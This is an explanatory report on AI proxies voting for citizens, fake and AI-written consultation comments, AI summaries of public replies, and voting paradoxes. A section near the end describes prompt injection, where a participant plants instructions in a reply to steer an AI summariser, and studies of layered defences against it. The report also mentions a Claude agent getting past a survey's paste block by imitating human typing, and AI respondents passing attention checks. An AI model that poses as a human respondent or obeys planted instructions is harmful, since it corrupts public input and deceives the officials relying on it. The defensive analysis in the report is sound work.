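### What 85% accuracy would mean

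Even 85% accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose 520,000 of a million citizens support a proposal, and their proxies are right for 85% of supporters and 85% of opponents. The proxies correctly vote yes for 442,000 supporters and mistakenly vote yes for 72,000 opponents. Reported support is then 51.4% instead of 52%, which is still a majority but a smaller one.

If the proxies are instead right for 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents, overall accuracy is still about 85%. But they vote yes for only 416,000 supporters and for 48,000 opponents, so reported support is 46.4% and the proposal fails.

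If the share of supporters is s, and AI proxies are right for a share a of supporters and b of opponents, reported support is sa + (1 − s)(1 − b). With true support at 52% and overall accuracy around 85%, the proxies report a majority against once they are about three percentage points less accurate for supporters than for opponents. A developer who publishes only overall accuracy hides this gap, which can decide a close vote.

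Such gaps are likely because proxies work better for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found that proxies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If support for a bus subsidy comes mainly from poorer people, their proxies will make more mistakes than the opponents' proxies, and the subsidy could lose even though most citizens support it. Proxies would close the gap in turnout between rich and poor, as Hidalgo hoped, but some of the new votes would contradict the views of the people they were cast for.

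At 85% accuracy, an AI voting for a citizen would misstate her view in 300 of 2,000 votes a year. Some of these errors may reflect her own inconsistency. In survey data cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint on 8.1% of questions when asked again ten days later. At that rate, she would contradict herself on about 160 of the 2,000 votes if asked again.

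The proxy will probably be least accurate for people who are unusual for their group. Peng and colleagues found that the answers of twins given 500 of a person's answers were closer to those of twins given only demographics than to the person's own. A personal proxy is meant to help voters whom parties represent badly, such as a conservative farmer who wants stricter pollution rules, but it may well vote as it would for a typical conservative farmer.

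If proxies also debate with one another, some will have more influence than others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,947 discussions in which AI agents divided a budget on behalf of simulated people. Agents pulled the budget closer to what their owners wanted when they spoke later, or when their owners told them to write more or cooperate less. Of the five models used, Claude Opus 5 got its owners the most and Mistral Large the least. An open market in proxies, which Hidalgo wanted as a protection against control by one company, could therefore give more power to people who pick a better model or know how to instruct it.

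### Errors that proxies share

When millions of proxies run on the same model, a slight bias in that model affects all of them. If it turns one supporter in twenty into an opponent, and the proxies make no other mistakes, measured support falls from 52% to 49.4%. Adding more proxies doesn't help, because they all share the same bias.

Peng and colleagues found signs of this. Their twins' answers were closer to the answers the same model gave without personal information than to real people's answers, and they varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers also showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their owners' answers did.

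Some models lean heavily towards voting no. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine language models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whatever the proposals' political direction. The share of answers that stayed the same when the question was asked in different languages ranged from 50% to 98%, depending on the model. These were the models' own votes, and a proxy would also have information about the citizen it represents. But a proxy that stays close to its underlying model could favour the status quo, as tired voters might, and vote differently for a French speaker and a German speaker who hold the same views.

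In one discussion on Habermolt, agents wrote 54 opinions by themselves, and 36 of these began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their owners. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its owner about the topic, but Low and colleagues had only 33 such opinions to study. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike as those from the site's own agents. Letting people choose between AI companies may therefore do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope.

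A company that updates a popular model could also change millions of votes overnight without any citizen changing her mind. A successful attack on the model could do the same.

### Old answers and new questions

A proxy's information also goes out of date. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used answers to a 2014 survey to predict how Americans would answer questions about their privacy habits in 2023. The overlap between predicted and real answers was 0.676, compared with a baseline of 0.780. General attitudes to privacy held up better than habits, probably because habits depend on particular technologies. A proxy may likewise have an accurate record that a citizen dislikes surveillance but no information about her view of a camera system developed after her interview.

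The AI can also be wrong from the first day if the question is unlike anything in its data. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), some researchers consider this the most basic obstacle to simulating people. Governments that consult citizens frequently would face this problem all the time, since they mostly need to ask about things they have not yet decided.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested 22 questions that were new to a survey or missing from its previous round. The spread of simulated answers differed detectably from that of real answers on 20 of the questions with an ordinary model, and on 21 or all 22 with fine-tuned models. People's answers to repeated questions hardly changed from year to year, so changing opinions can't explain the errors.

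The simulated people also appeared to know more than real residents did. The ordinary model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, one of the survey's subjects, but 56% of real residents knew nothing about it. If a government asked proxies about a subject like this, it would get a confident public verdict on something most of the public knew nothing about.

### Whether there is a preference to predict

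Schneier and Sanders's most basic worry is that people form their preferences by taking part in politics, so there may be none for an AI proxy to predict. In their AI Frontiers extract, they add that someone who starts to believe the AI's version of her preferences could lose any conviction of her own. The proxy would then seem more accurate, because she would be copying it.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, identify two problems with AI proxies. The first is that proxies treat preferences as fixed, which designers could partly solve by interviewing people several times. The second is that citizens lose the chance to change their minds by dealing with people who disagree, and more interviews with a machine don't restore it. Lazar and Manuali value contact with people who disagree for its own sake and because it helps the losing side accept the result.

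An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute goes further, arguing that people get their political views from families, parties, churches and campaigns, and rarely by looking inward. They revise those views while bargaining with other groups. One of its examples is the American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, then had to share the discussion with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of what was fair. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept. Proxies trained on everyone's opinions in the first year would have settled the matter much sooner, but using opinions that the debate later changed.

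There is a little evidence on how much people lose by sending a proxy. In another part of their study, Anthis and colleagues asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after a discussion. Budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when people took part directly, and by 13.9 points when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them.

The small difference suggests that people can still learn when an agent speaks for them. But participants in this experiment rated the discussion as it happened, and people whose proxies vote unseen could not do that. The direct discussions were also with AI agents, so nobody had to face another human who disagreed. Some of the change would probably have happened without any discussion, because few people divide a budget exactly the same way twice.

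The objection matters less for small decisions. Most citizens will never debate the design of a parking permit, with or without proxies, and officials now decide such things without knowing what the public thinks. The objection matters most for new or divisive questions, where people have the most to learn from one another and the losers most need a reason to accept the result.

### Advising the owner or asking more often

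One reply is that a proxy could advise its owner and leave the vote to her. It could tell her which of this month's questions involve things she cares about and explain how each option fits what she has said before. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that AI should help citizens express their views and understand each other's, but not speak for them.

Advice can carry the same shared errors, though. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had Google's Gemini recommend parties to German voters based on their policy views. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them. A model that used experts' ratings of the parties' positions matched 20% to the AfD, and only 15% said they had voted for it. This doesn't prove that Gemini was wrong, since people also choose parties for reasons other than policy, and Gemini may have placed the parties differently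 from the experts. But if millions of people took its advice, how one company's model places the parties could change an election.

Schneier and Sanders also suggest that a proxy could check its guesses with its owner as often as she likes. These checks would correct some mistakes and make her think about some of the questions.

Every week, the site Habermolt emails each user the action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them, and lets them edit it. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but it is at least as likely that many never looked. Corrections also change only the agent's future opinions, so users have to find and fix similar mistakes in past discussions themselves.

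An owner might realistically answer 50 questions a year, which takes two and a half hours. If the proxy is right on 85% of the other 1,950, it still gets about 290 wrong, so asking the owner barely reduces the number of mistakes. It can make the remaining mistakes less harmful if the proxy asks about subjects that are new, that matter to the owner or that look likely to produce a close result. The proxy could also leave an answer blank when it has little evidence of the owner's views. But blanks would be more common among people whose views the model predicts badly, which would bring back the old gap in turnout.

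### Auditing proxies against people

The only way to know how well proxies represent the public is to ask people the same questions. An independent auditor would draw a random sample of owners only after the proxies had recorded their answers, so that developers couldn't tune the proxies to the test. The owners would answer without seeing their proxies' answers. The auditor would publish the proxies' accuracy separately for supporters and opponents, for different groups, and for new and familiar subjects.

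The auditor also needs a baseline for overall accuracy. If a model given only people's age, education and party does as well as the full proxy, as one nearly did in Peng and colleagues' test, there is little reason to collect everyone's personal data. The auditor could also ask some people the same questions twice, ten days apart, to see how often their answers match.

The auditor could test the objection about forming preferences by giving half the sample a balanced briefing and time to talk with others before they answer. If the two halves gave similar answers, skipping the debate would have made little difference to the proxies' answers. If 45% of the unbriefed half and 60% of the briefed half supported a proposal, even a perfect copy of the unbriefed half's opinions would be a poor guide to what an informed public wanted.

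A sample of 1,000 people would easily reveal the gap if proxies were right for 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents. Reliably detecting a three-point gap, which is enough to reverse a 52% majority, would take more than 4,000 people. As with any sample, non-response could bias the results.

The auditor can also use the sample to correct the proxies' total. Let H be support among the people in the sample, P₁ the support their proxies report, and P₂ the support all citizens' proxies report. The corrected estimate is H + λ(P₂ − P₁), where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose H is 50.5%, P₁ is 45.0% and P₂ is 46.4%. The proxies in the sample report less support than all citizens' proxies do, so the sample probably contains slightly too few supporters. With λ at 1, the corrected estimate is 51.9%, close to the true 52%.

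The method works even when proxies are badly biased, because the bias affects P₁ and P₂ equally. But it makes the estimate more precise only if the proxies can tell individuals apart. If proxies are right for 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents, the correlation is about 0.7, and with the best choice of λ, 1,000 human answers would give an estimate as precise as nearly 2,000 would without proxies. With GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.22, they would be equivalent to about 1,050. Wang and colleagues looked at 12 behavioural experiments using an earlier model and found a typical correlation of about 0.03, which would be equivalent to adding roughly one person to the 1,000.

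The correction fixes the total but can't show which individual votes were wrong. If proxies cast binding votes, the auditor might know that about 150,000 of a million were wrong but be unable to tell any citizen whether hers was one of them.

An auditor who checked only some questions would have to assume that the proxies make similar errors on the rest. That assumption is risky, as Wang and colleagues found when they applied corrections from one group of Americans to predictions for another. With 500 human answers, the average gap between GPT-5.4's estimates and the original survey fell from 26 points to under 4, but the gap for Llama 4 Scout stayed at about 29 points however many answers they used. The second group had never answered the questions, so nobody could check whether even GPT-5.4's improved estimates were right for them.

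Auditing every question would remove the guesswork, but also most of the need for proxies. A government that put each of its 2,000 questions to 1,000 people would already have a fair estimate of public opinion. At the accuracy in these tests, adding millions of proxies would improve that estimate about as much as asking 50 more people.

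## Checking that answers are real and fairly summarised

An audit that compares AI proxies with people works only if the people are real. In an open consultation, somebody may answer in other people's names or answer hundreds of times. Even when every answer is genuine, officials who ask thousands of questions can't read them all, so an AI has to summarise them. The summaries may omit or distort some of what people wrote.

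### Fake comments before chatbots

The best-documented case of mass fake answers came before today's language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission planned to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access. The commission received more than 22 million comments on the plan, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

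About 8.5 million of the fake 2017 comments on net neutrality came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for, 7.7 million from a 19-year-old college student, and the rest from unknown sources, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* adds that some 8.5 million of the fakes used real people's names and details without consent. The industry had hired marketing firms to find supporters of the repeal, but three of them made up the support instead. The three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but the New York attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. So a company that pays for public support may get fake comments without asking for them.

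Fakes outnumbered real comments by more than four to one, so they would have decided the outcome if comments had been votes. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law focuses on the arguments in comments and doesn't require American agencies to consider how many they receive. A frequent consultation that counts answers would lose this protection against fakes.

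The published count can be wrong even if nobody invents a comment. Regulations.gov collects comments for US agencies, and until September 2026 its form asked anyone attaching a file how many people it represented. The site added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change the rules for federal grants, but the real number was about 164,000.

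### What AI adds

People can use AI to respond to a consultation in three different ways. Someone can use it to impersonate a real person, writing in their name without their knowledge. One person can use it to respond many times under invented names. And a citizen can use it to put her own opinion into words, which isn't fraud. If officials treat all three as "AI comments", they will either accept fakes or turn away honest people.

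A recent case in California seems to involve impersonation. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency rejected new clean-air rules by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emailed comments against them. Canary Media reports that a consultant with industry ties hired CiviClick, which runs an AI-powered campaign platform, to deliver the emails. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written, according to a statement from supporters of the rules published by CleanTechnica (2026).

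CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, Government Technology reports. That could plausibly explain most of the messages, since only 4% of those people would have had to agree. The three denials suggest that some comments were false, but they don't show how many were, or whether those changed any board member's vote.

Impersonation doesn't require AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that a 2026 examination of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a US rule on retirement savings found some in the names of dead people. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes local officials receiving masses of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Neither article attributes the comments to AI. The biggest change AI brings is probably that fakes become harder to spot,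 because it can word every message differently, while form letters repeat the same sentences.

AI agents can also fill in questionnaires. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Westwood, in which a fairly simple AI respondent passed about 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions that catch people who aren't reading. The AI respondent could also push a survey's results in a chosen direction.

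Some commercial AI agents refuse to take surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Google's Gemini agent turned down a survey in all 90 trials because the consent form asked for real human answers. Perplexity's agent completed one version in 7 of 30 attempts, and each time it chose the answer saying it couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use AI. The Claude agent got past a block on pasting text by imitating human typing. Refusals offer little protection, because an attacker can use whichever agent cooperates.

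A video test was harder for agents to pass. A study cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that 98% of people on Prolific, a paid survey platform, passed it, while AI agents passed in 17% of 240 runs. At that rate, an agent that can keep trying under new names would pass about once in six attempts. If a million real people took the test, 2% of them, or 20,000 people, would be wrongly shut out.

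Honest use of AI is probably far more common than fraud. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party said AI had helped to write half the emails her team receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's report. She called it an avalanche, compared with a small stream in 2024. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of people on a large online work platform said they used language models to answer open questions. Answers written with the models' help were more alike than those people wrote themselves.

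Similar AI-written answers can mislead officials. If thousands of people who oppose a bus lane ask the same chatbot to explain why, the argument it produces most often will look like the public's main concern. Banning AI would be a poor solution because it would disadvantage people who write badly or in a second language, and AI-detection software would wrongly flag some people who wrote their own answers. A multiple-choice question alongside the text box at least records which side each person is on.

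### Why obscure questions are the cheapest to capture

Suppose 2,000 people answer a question and split evenly. An attacker who adds 100 fake answers to one side turns the tie into a lead of 52.4% to 47.6%. If a million people had answered, the same lead would take 50,000 fakes.

If a government asks 2,000 such questions a year, 200,000 fake answers could swing all of them. That is about 1% of the number of fakes in the net neutrality case. A result of 52.4% also looks normal, and few journalists will investigate a vote on parking charges.

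Officials can check that answers are real by contacting a random sample of the people who supposedly gave them. If 100 of the 2,100 answers use real people's names without permission, contacting 60 people gives about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of those people, assuming everyone replies. The method is much less effective at detecting invented people, because they never reply and many real people don't either.

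### Proving that each answer comes from one person

Officials have three main ways to limit fake answers, and each has a different cost.

| Method | What it prevents | What it misses | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check at every vote | Invented people, repeat answers and most impersonation | Borrowed or stolen logins | People without accepted documents, and anyone who wants privacy |
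| One-person credential | Invented people and repeat answers | Sold or borrowed credentials | People who can't enrol or who lose their device |
| Random invitation | Floods of answers from people who weren't invited | Invitees who let somebody else answer | People who aren't drawn or aren't on the register |

The simplest way to check identity is to have people log in with an official ID and mark them off a list, as a polling station does. But if the system stores names with answers, a person's 2,000 answers a year make a very detailed record of their politics, which a later government could misuse or a hacker could steal.

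Identity checks can also change results by excluding people. Suppose 5% of adults have no accepted ID, and 70% of them support a proposal, compared with 49.5% of everyone else. Then 50.5% of all adults support the proposal, but it loses if only people with accepted ID can respond.

A one-person credential is a digital pass that proves its holder is one real person without revealing who they are. An office checks each person's identity once and issues the pass. The pass produces a different code for each question, but always the same code if the holder answers that question again. The system can therefore reject a second answer to the same question, but it can't connect someone's view on parking with their view on abortion. People still have to trust the office that issues the passes, and if someone loses the phone that holds their pass, the office has to replace the pass without letting them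 answer twice.

Better privacy makes AI use harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* finds that signs of AI appear both in single answers and in the pattern of a person's answers. Nobody can look for that pattern across different questions if they can't link the person's answers. A credential also can't stop its owner from handing it to an AI agent, so it proves that one person is entitled to each answer, but not that she gave it herself.

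Random invitation makes fake identities much less useful. In a city of a million adults, an attacker who controls 1% of the identities could submit 10,000 answers to an open vote, enough to swamp 2,000 genuine ones, but would get only about ten into a random sample of 1,000 people. Each invitation needs a single-use code, and the register has to be up to date, or it will include the dead and miss people who have just moved or have no fixed address. For minor questions, random invitation probably gives the most protection for the least intrusion, although it stops most people from answering questions they care about.

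### Organised answers from real people

None of these methods detects a campaign if all its supporters are real people. Britain's Independent Water Commission (2025), which used the government's AI tool Consult to help analyse responses, received 50,114 responses to its review of the water industry. Of these, 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns run by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, and the other 1,769 came directly by web form, email or post.

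The Commission merged campaign answers with the others where the campaign had asked the same question, and noted where this greatly increased the numbers. It reported the other campaign answers separately, including 970 responses that followed a single template.

Merging campaign responses with direct ones can hide what the direct respondents think. On a question about who was responding, the Commission had 1,650 direct answers and 24,340 from a joint campaign. If 20% of a direct group that size and 80% of the campaign's supporters backed a policy, the merged figure would be 76%. Showing the two figures side by side is more informative, and it still counts the campaign's supporters without treating the size of a mailing list as a measure of public opinion.

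### How an AI summary loses a reason

*Consult*, by the British technology department (DSIT), describes a tool of the same name that first works out whether each reply agrees or disagrees with the proposal. The tool then lists the topics people raise, merges similar ones, rewrites them in neutral language, and labels every reply with the topics it mentions. Officials can change the list of topics before the labelling, and they get a count for each topic at the end.

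A reason can disappear at any of these steps. Merging may put "the road will flood my house" under "environmental concerns". Neutral wording creates a topic such as "cost", which covers both people who think a plan is too expensive and people who think it is cheap. The count then means little unless officials also check who agreed. A reason that isn't on the list may be recorded as "other" or not at all.

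AI can also draft a common statement, a short text meant for most participants to accept. Such a statement can leave out a minority's view even if nothing goes wrong technically. Suppose 1,900 people oppose a road because of its cost and 100 because it would flood their homes. Nearly everyone would accept "Residents oppose the road because it costs too much", but that statement omits the flood risk, which the engineers most need to know about.

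Human analysts miss rare views too. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the department's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 replies. An analyst who reads 150 has a 95% chance of seeing a point made by 2% of people, but only a 14% chance of seeing one made by 0.1%. The department's tool, CAT, processes every reply and keeps a separate list of rare but useful points, so it could miss fewer of them than people do.

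### How well AI sorting matches human sorting

British evaluators mostly use the F1 score, which combines the share of a person's labels that the AI also found with the share of the AI's labels that the person accepts. A perfect match scores 1. If a reviewer labels a reply A and C and the AI labels it only A, the AI has found half the right labels and added no wrong ones, so its F1 score is about 0.67.

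| Consultation | AI compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 (in an earlier exercise) |
| Water industry review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits reform | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport, people working separately from the AI | 0.75 | – |
| Transport, people correcting the AI's labels | 0.93 | – |

These are good scores for a task on which people often disagree. In the benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) also found almost the same accuracy for disabled and non-disabled respondents. The Incubator, a government team, was evaluating a tool it had built itself.

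But the comparison between AI and people is weaker evidence for the AI than it seems. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers saw Consult's labels first and changed those they disagreed with. They left the labels on 73% of replies unchanged, while two reviewers gave identical labels to only 65%. Suppose two reviewers start with the same AI labels and each independently changes them on 27% of replies. Each will match the AI on 73% of replies, but both will leave the labels unchanged on only 53%. The AI will seem closer to each reviewer than they are to each other, whether or not it was right. Experts had also revised the themes between the two tests.

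The UK government says that in the water review, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A third group no better than the other two could match at least one of them about 80% of the time, if the matches were independent. Consult's lead is much smaller on F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison.

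The transport department tested more directly how seeing the AI's work affects people's judgements. When people and the AI worked separately, the AI found 75% of the themes that people found, ranging from 57% to 85% on individual questions. When officials started from the AI's list, they judged that it had found 90%. Labelling scores also rose, from 0.75 to 0.93. The lower figures are the safer guide because anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first suggestion, explains part of the gap. The size of that part is unknown, since the two tests used different replies and the tool improved along the way.

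Errors in the list of themes also carry over into the labels, since an AI can't label a reply with a theme it has missed. The department cites a study by Francis and colleagues in which models found the themes and labelled the replies without human help, and the best reached an F1 score of only 0.45. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

Labelling errors can change which theme ranks first, although evaluators often say small ones don't matter if the ranking stays the same. In the Scottish evaluation, the ranking mostly held, but on one question Consult put theme A first, with 318 mentions to theme B's 277, while reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) calls the top three unchanged, but they were the same three themes in a different order. A minister who asked for the public's main concern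 would have been told A by Consult and B by the reviewers.

The same evaluation gives the clearest evidence of reasons being lost. Consult used the label "other", for points not on its list, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they were replacing "no reason given", so the AI had missed what a reviewer thought was a reason. Some reviewers used "other" by mistake, or just to mark a negative reply. Reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original, longer list, which means many of these reasons were lost when the list was shortened.

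Ranking tests aren't designed to catch such losses. The benefits evaluation left out every theme that fewer than 5% of replies mentioned. Reviewers found that 4.5% of replies, or about 3,200, made a point that wasn't on the list of themes. The Incubator reasonably concludes that the list had missed no common theme, but a rare theme may reveal a fault in the policy.

Consult did worse at first on replies to a campaign about the same benefits. When two people reviewed each reply, Consult scored 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other. In a later check with one reviewer per reply, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator calls this encouraging but doesn't explain why the score rose. Consult's good results elsewhere may therefore not carry over to a new kind of reply, which would need fresh tests.

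### Text that steers the AI

A fake answer normally counts only once, but a single answer can do more damage if an AI writes the summary, because a language model processes its instructions and the public's answers as one stream of text. A participant can include instructions for the model in their answer, a technique called prompt injection. Identity checks don't prevent this, since the attacker may be a real citizen answering once.

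Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks on an AI that writes consensus statements, using data from a 2023 British experiment in which people discussed political questions. Text submitted by an attacker could promote a view, suppress one, or redirect the statement. How well the attacks worked depended on how opinion was divided and on the style of argument.

The thesis also examines a layered defence that detects suspicious submissions, converts opinions into a structured form before the AI drafts anything, and further trains the model to resist attacks. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that reasoning makes models more robust, which does not mean they are safe. Attackers can also adapt to a defence once they know about it, so it would be unwise to let an AI-written statement settle a binding decision by itself.

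Officials can limit the damage by counting people's positions separately from their written comments. If people choose "for", "against" or "unsure" from a list, ordinary software can add up the choices, and nothing they write in the comment box can alter the total.

### Checking a summary

The most basic check is to link every claim in a summary to the replies behind it. If the summary says that shopkeepers fear losing trade, a reader should be able to open those replies and count them. This exposes invented claims but not omissions. To find omissions, an auditor has to draw replies at random and look for their main points in the summary. Participants could do the same with their own replies if the system showed them how it had labelled them.

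Repeating a run shows how much the output depends on chance. The transport department averaged its separate tests over five runs because the output varied. CAT shuffles the replies and applies a label only if most of its models agree. The Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* describes a similar vote among three models, used for a consultation on council tax. Two researchers then reviewed the labels at least three times per round. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a label is right, because similar models can make the same mistake. CAT's published margins of error show how much a theme's share might vary with a different sample of replies, but not how often the AI mislabels replies.

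Officials can adapt repeat runs to catch replies that steer the AI's summary. They can split 2,000 replies randomly into two halves, have the AI summarise each, and compare the summaries. If one half produces a very different summary, they can keep dividing that half until they find the replies responsible. If removing a single reply changes the summary, that reply has far too much influence.

People can check labels quickly. Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per reply in the benefits consultation and 23 in the Scottish one, though long replies took over a minute. At 20 to 60 seconds each, checking 1,000 replies to each of 2,000 questions a year would take 11,000 to 33,000 hours, or roughly 7 to 20 full-time staff. Agreeing on the themes is harder. The Scottish officials found it exhausting, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process wouldn't be sustainable for future consultations.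 Some reviewers should label a sample without seeing the AI's suggestions, because a careless reviewer who accepts every suggestion makes the AI look perfect.

The organisers can also ask participants whether a summary is fair, but a high overall approval rate can hide the fact that it misrepresents a smaller group. If 1,800 of the 2,000 people who opposed the road approve of the statement about its cost, the approval rate is 90%, even if all 100 of those who fear flooding reject it. Officials should report approval separately for people who gave different reasons, and print the objections of any group that mostly rejects the summary.

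## Turning answers on one issue into a decision

Even a fair count may not settle what the public wants. With two options, the one with more votes wins. But with three, there can be a majority cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Whichever option the government picks, a majority would prefer one of the others.

Suppose three residents have to decide what to build on an empty plot.

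| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Housing | School |
| Ben | Housing | School | Park |
| Cleo | School | Park | Housing |

Ana and Cleo prefer the park to housing, Ana and Ben prefer housing to the school, and Ben and Cleo prefer the school to the park. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but adding up their votes produces a circle.

If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can make any of the three win.

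| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park or housing | Park | Park or school | School |
| Housing or school | Housing | Housing or park | Park |
| School or park | School | School or housing | Housing |

The option held back until the second vote wins every time. A cycle can also occur when none of the votes are close. If 35% of a city shared Ana's ranking, 33% Ben's and 32% Cleo's, every option would lose to another by about two to one.

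Ana can avoid the worst result if she knows how the others will vote. When the first vote is between the park and housing, honest voting leads to the school, her last choice. If she votes for housing instead, housing wins the first vote and then beats the school, so she gets her second choice. Giving an answer other than one's true preference to get a better result is called strategic voting.

### What the theorems prove

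Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted a rule that works for any combination of rankings, puts A above B whenever everybody does, compares A with B using only people's views of those two, and does not simply copy one person's ranking. He proved that no rule meets all these conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails because some combinations of rankings give a cycle instead of a collective ranking. This is Condorcet's paradox, which is why *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) calls Arrow's theorem a generalisation of it.

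Rules that always produce a ranking have to give up some other desirable property. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of voters rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. For every 100 voters, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins. Without C on the ballot, A would win by 60 to 40. An official who wanted B could get it by adding C, which is nobody's first choice.

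Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often these problems occur, or that all rules are equally bad. It doesn't apply to choices between two options, or to rules that use more information than rankings, such as ratings of how much each person would gain or lose.

Richard McKelvey's theorem covers policies that differ in at least two ways, such as spending on roads and on schools. A series of majority votes can lead from any such policy to any other, unless voters' favourite policies balance almost perfectly around one point. The theorem assumes that someone can propose any policy, and that people vote for whichever of the two policies in front of them they prefer, without considering later votes.

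Dividing money shows how this can happen. Three districts, A, B and C, have equal populations and share €100 million. At first A and B get €50 million each and C gets nothing. A proposal to give A 60 and C 40 wins because A and C both gain. A proposal to give B 10 and C 90 then wins because B and C both gain. After two majority votes, A has gone from 50 to nothing and B from 50 to 10, so most people are much worse off than at the start.

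The theorem doesn't show that real votes wander like this. Few people have that much control over the agenda, and voters may see where it is leading, although work on legislatures by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues suggests that foresight doesn't always protect them.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule either always follows the same person's wishes or sometimes rewards a voter for giving a false ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often a voter could gain this way, whether voters would know enough to do it, or whether false rankings would make the result worse. In a single majority vote between two options, voting for the one you like less can't help you.

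### The Bern referendum of 2004

On 28 November 2004, a binding vote in the Swiss canton of Bern on how to raise its employees' pay produced a majority cycle. Bochsler (2010) reconstructs the vote in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*. Under the existing law, everyone got an automatic rise each year. The cantonal parliament wanted to base rises on performance alone. Since 1993, opponents of a new law in Bern have been able to propose their own version as well as try to block it. Their "people's amendment" would have made half of the money automatic and tied the other half to performance. All three options set aside the same amount of money for rises.

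The ballot paper asked voters to compare each reform with the status quo, and then the two reforms with each other. Turnout was 32.8%.

| Comparison | Winner | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's plan or the status quo | Parliament's plan, 51.6% | 13,150 |
| People's amendment or the status quo | Status quo, 50.6% | 14,782 |
| Parliament's plan or the people's amendment | People's amendment, 51.1% | 18,109 |

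Under the rule printed on the ballot, a reform that beat the status quo would become law, and the last question would count only if both reforms did so. Only parliament's plan beat the status quo, so it became law, even though most people who compared it with the amendment preferred the amendment. Many parliaments instead vote first between the two reforms and then between the winner and the status quo. In that order, the amendment would have beaten parliament's plan and then lost to the status quo, leaving the old law in place.

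The press blamed confused voters, who had supposedly given contradictory answers. Bochsler thinks strategic voting is a more likely explanation. The right-wing parties and employers' groups recommended parliament's plan first, the status quo second and, oddly, the amendment last, even though it went exactly halfway towards what they wanted. Their official argument against the amendment was that pay shouldn't rise automatically, but that is an even stronger argument against the status quo.

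Ranking the amendment last made sense as a tactic, though. If the amendment had also beaten the status quo, the last question would have counted and the amendment would have become law. It lost to the status quo by only 2,688 votes. About 1,350 people, or 0.6% of those who voted, could have reversed that result by switching sides on that question.

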